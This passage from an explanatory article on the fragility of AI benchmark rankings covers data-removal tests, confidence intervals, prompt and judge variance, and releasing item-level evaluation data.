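Konrad and Kuschnig offer a better test, which checks whether the most influential part of a dataset has more influence than we would expect from chance, given that the analyst went looking for it. In data on 20,800 law students, removing 77 students reversed the sign of one estimate, but that much influence was within the normal range. Removing a different set of 17 only reduced the estimate by about half, yet their influence was excessive. Checking only for a reversal can therefore flag normal influence and miss excessive influence.

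Their method is for linear regression, but the same idea applies to the example. Every item that only A solved has the same effect on its lead, so no six of them can be unusually influential, although a repository can be. If the 31 items on which the models differ were scattered at random among the 50 repositories, A would lead by four or more items in at least one repository only about 1% of the time. A repository with such a lead deserves a closer look, whether the cause turns out to be a fault or a real strength of A's.

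A related objection is that worst-case removal picks out items that no real fault would affect together. This is a strong objection to counting single items and a weaker one to counting clusters, because a broken test program really can affect all the items it grades. It helps to keep three kinds of removal apart:

| Removal | Result in the example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case: the six items that favour A most | B leads | How few errors could reverse the ranking if they fell in the worst places |
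| Plausible cluster: all items from one repository, or one test program | A leads without any one repository; B leads without the newer test program | Whether one fault of a known kind could be responsible for the ranking |
| Random: 50 items chosen by chance | B leads about 0.2% of the time | Whether scattered errors or a slightly smaller benchmark would be likely to change the ranking |

Random removal is the most reassuring of these tests and the least demanding. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025), samples of ten questions correctly ranked two models that were two points apart on MMLU-Pro no more than 65% of the time, however the researchers selected the questions. Random samples of 500 did so more than 90% of the time. An evaluator can use these figures to decide how many questions a comparison needs, but not to find out whether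 the questions share a fault, because a random sample has the same faults as the full benchmark.

There is some direct evidence that the choice of items matters for plausible clusters. According to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), a tool called BenchMarker looked for badly written questions in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, and removing the ones it found changed model rankings more than removing questions at random. But these questions may also have been harder or covered different subjects, so this doesn't prove that the bad writing caused the changes.

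### Confidence intervals and larger benchmarks

Another objection is that confidence intervals already show all this. In the example, the interval does show the main point, that B may be better, because it runs from −1.6 to 3.6.

The two methods can disagree on larger benchmarks. In an earlier example with 1,000 tasks, removing 26 erased a statistically significant lead. This happens because, as Broderick and colleagues show, the standard error shrinks towards zero as a dataset grows, but the change an analyst can produce by removing a fixed share of the data does not.

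The interval can still be correct. It measures the error from randomly sampling items from the population that interests the reader. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) points out that the assumption of sampling from that population fails when the future population differs from the sampled one, as it usually does when a company uses a model on its own code. The removal test identifies which items to check, which an interval can't do, but it doesn't give the probability that the ranking is wrong, so a careful report needs both.

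Adding more tasks may not solve the problem. Oh argues that new tasks often resemble the old ones, with the same sources and grading methods, and so add little independent evidence. When Oh sampled different numbers of MMLU subjects, from seven to all 57, the share of model pairs that failed the study's tests for a convincing lead stayed about the same overall.

Two of the tests behind Oh's result check whether the leader wins on most subjects and whether its average advantage is large compared with the variation between subjects. Adding subjects would make both measurements more precise, but there is no reason to expect the leader to win a larger share of them. Oh's result is therefore good evidence that models have different strengths, but weak evidence that larger benchmarks leave the average just as uncertain. Tasks from new sources do make the average more precise, because they raise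 the effective sample size.

Practitioners may also say that they only need the average. If a buyer must pick A or B today and has no other information, A is indeed the better guess because its average is higher. If the two models are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm. Fragility matters more when someone bases a consequential decision on a small difference, such as awarding a contract to whichever model ranks first or announcing that one model is safer than another.

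### Errors from prompts, temperature and judges

Removing items can't reveal a fault that affects every item. All 500 items in the example use the same prompt template, so removing the items that use it would leave nothing to score. The only way to test the template is to run the evaluation again with a different one.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a way to measure such effects, called total evaluation error. It adds the uncertainty from prompt wording, judges and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) to the usual uncertainty from the choice of items. In simplified form, leaving out judges and temperature,

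variance of the average score = σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(items × prompts)/(N × V) + σ²(remaining noise)/(N × V × R)

Here N is the number of items, V the number of prompt wordings and R the number of repeated runs. The σ²(items × prompts) term covers cases where a wording helps on some items and hurts on others. Most evaluations use one wording, so V is 1 and the second term stays the same however many items they add. An ordinary interval leaves this term out, so it becomes less likely to contain the right answer as N grows.

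Messing tested this on 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Each of three judges graded every response eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, making 50,760 judgments at a cost of about $12. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the total variance, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The ordinary standard error was 43% too small, and 95% intervals based on it contained the right value only 80% of the time.

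Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running the full set of combinations cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost. Most of the judges' disagreement was about individual responses, so adding items also helped.

The 44% figure rose to 61% when Messing used three leading commercial models as judges, and fell to 28% with three open models and to 24% in a rerun with the original mix. Wording may also matter more than the study suggests, because a language model wrote most of the five versions, which may have been unusually similar. As described earlier, Zhang found that small changes in a judge's instructions moved harmful-response rates by many points.

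On MMLU, which is scored without a judge, Messing reports that the ordinary standard error was 57% too small. That figure overstates the problem for someone who wants to know how one particular model performed, because the wider interval also allows for the choice of model being tested. The ordinary intervals for individual models still contained the right value 93% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

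These corrections are also more useful for a single score than for a ranking. A ranking is unreliable mainly when a judge is stricter with one model than with the other, and Messing's method doesn't yet measure that. Averaging several judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. To check a ranking, an evaluator should grade both models' responses with each judge and each wording, and report how often the order changes.

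### When item results are unpublished

Nobody outside the evaluation team can run most of these tests from the headline scores. Totals of 400 and 395 show that A leads by five items, but the cluster flip count could be anything from one to six. B may also not be ahead in any repository, in which case no removal could reverse the ranking.

Every evaluation produces the necessary data, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* says evaluators routinely discard it after calculating the scores. To show that they could publish it instead, the paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. OpenEval also records the exact input each model received and the settings used, so others can group items by more than their subject.

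Some evaluators worry that releasing items will contaminate future models' training data. The paper suggests keeping some items private, giving access only to verified researchers, or waiting for a fixed period before release. Most of the procedure above doesn't require releasing the questions, because a table of item numbers, passes and failures, with labels for source, template, topic and grading path, is enough to find the decisive clusters. Only the last step requires reading the items, and an evaluator could let an outside reviewer read a few dozen of them in confidence.
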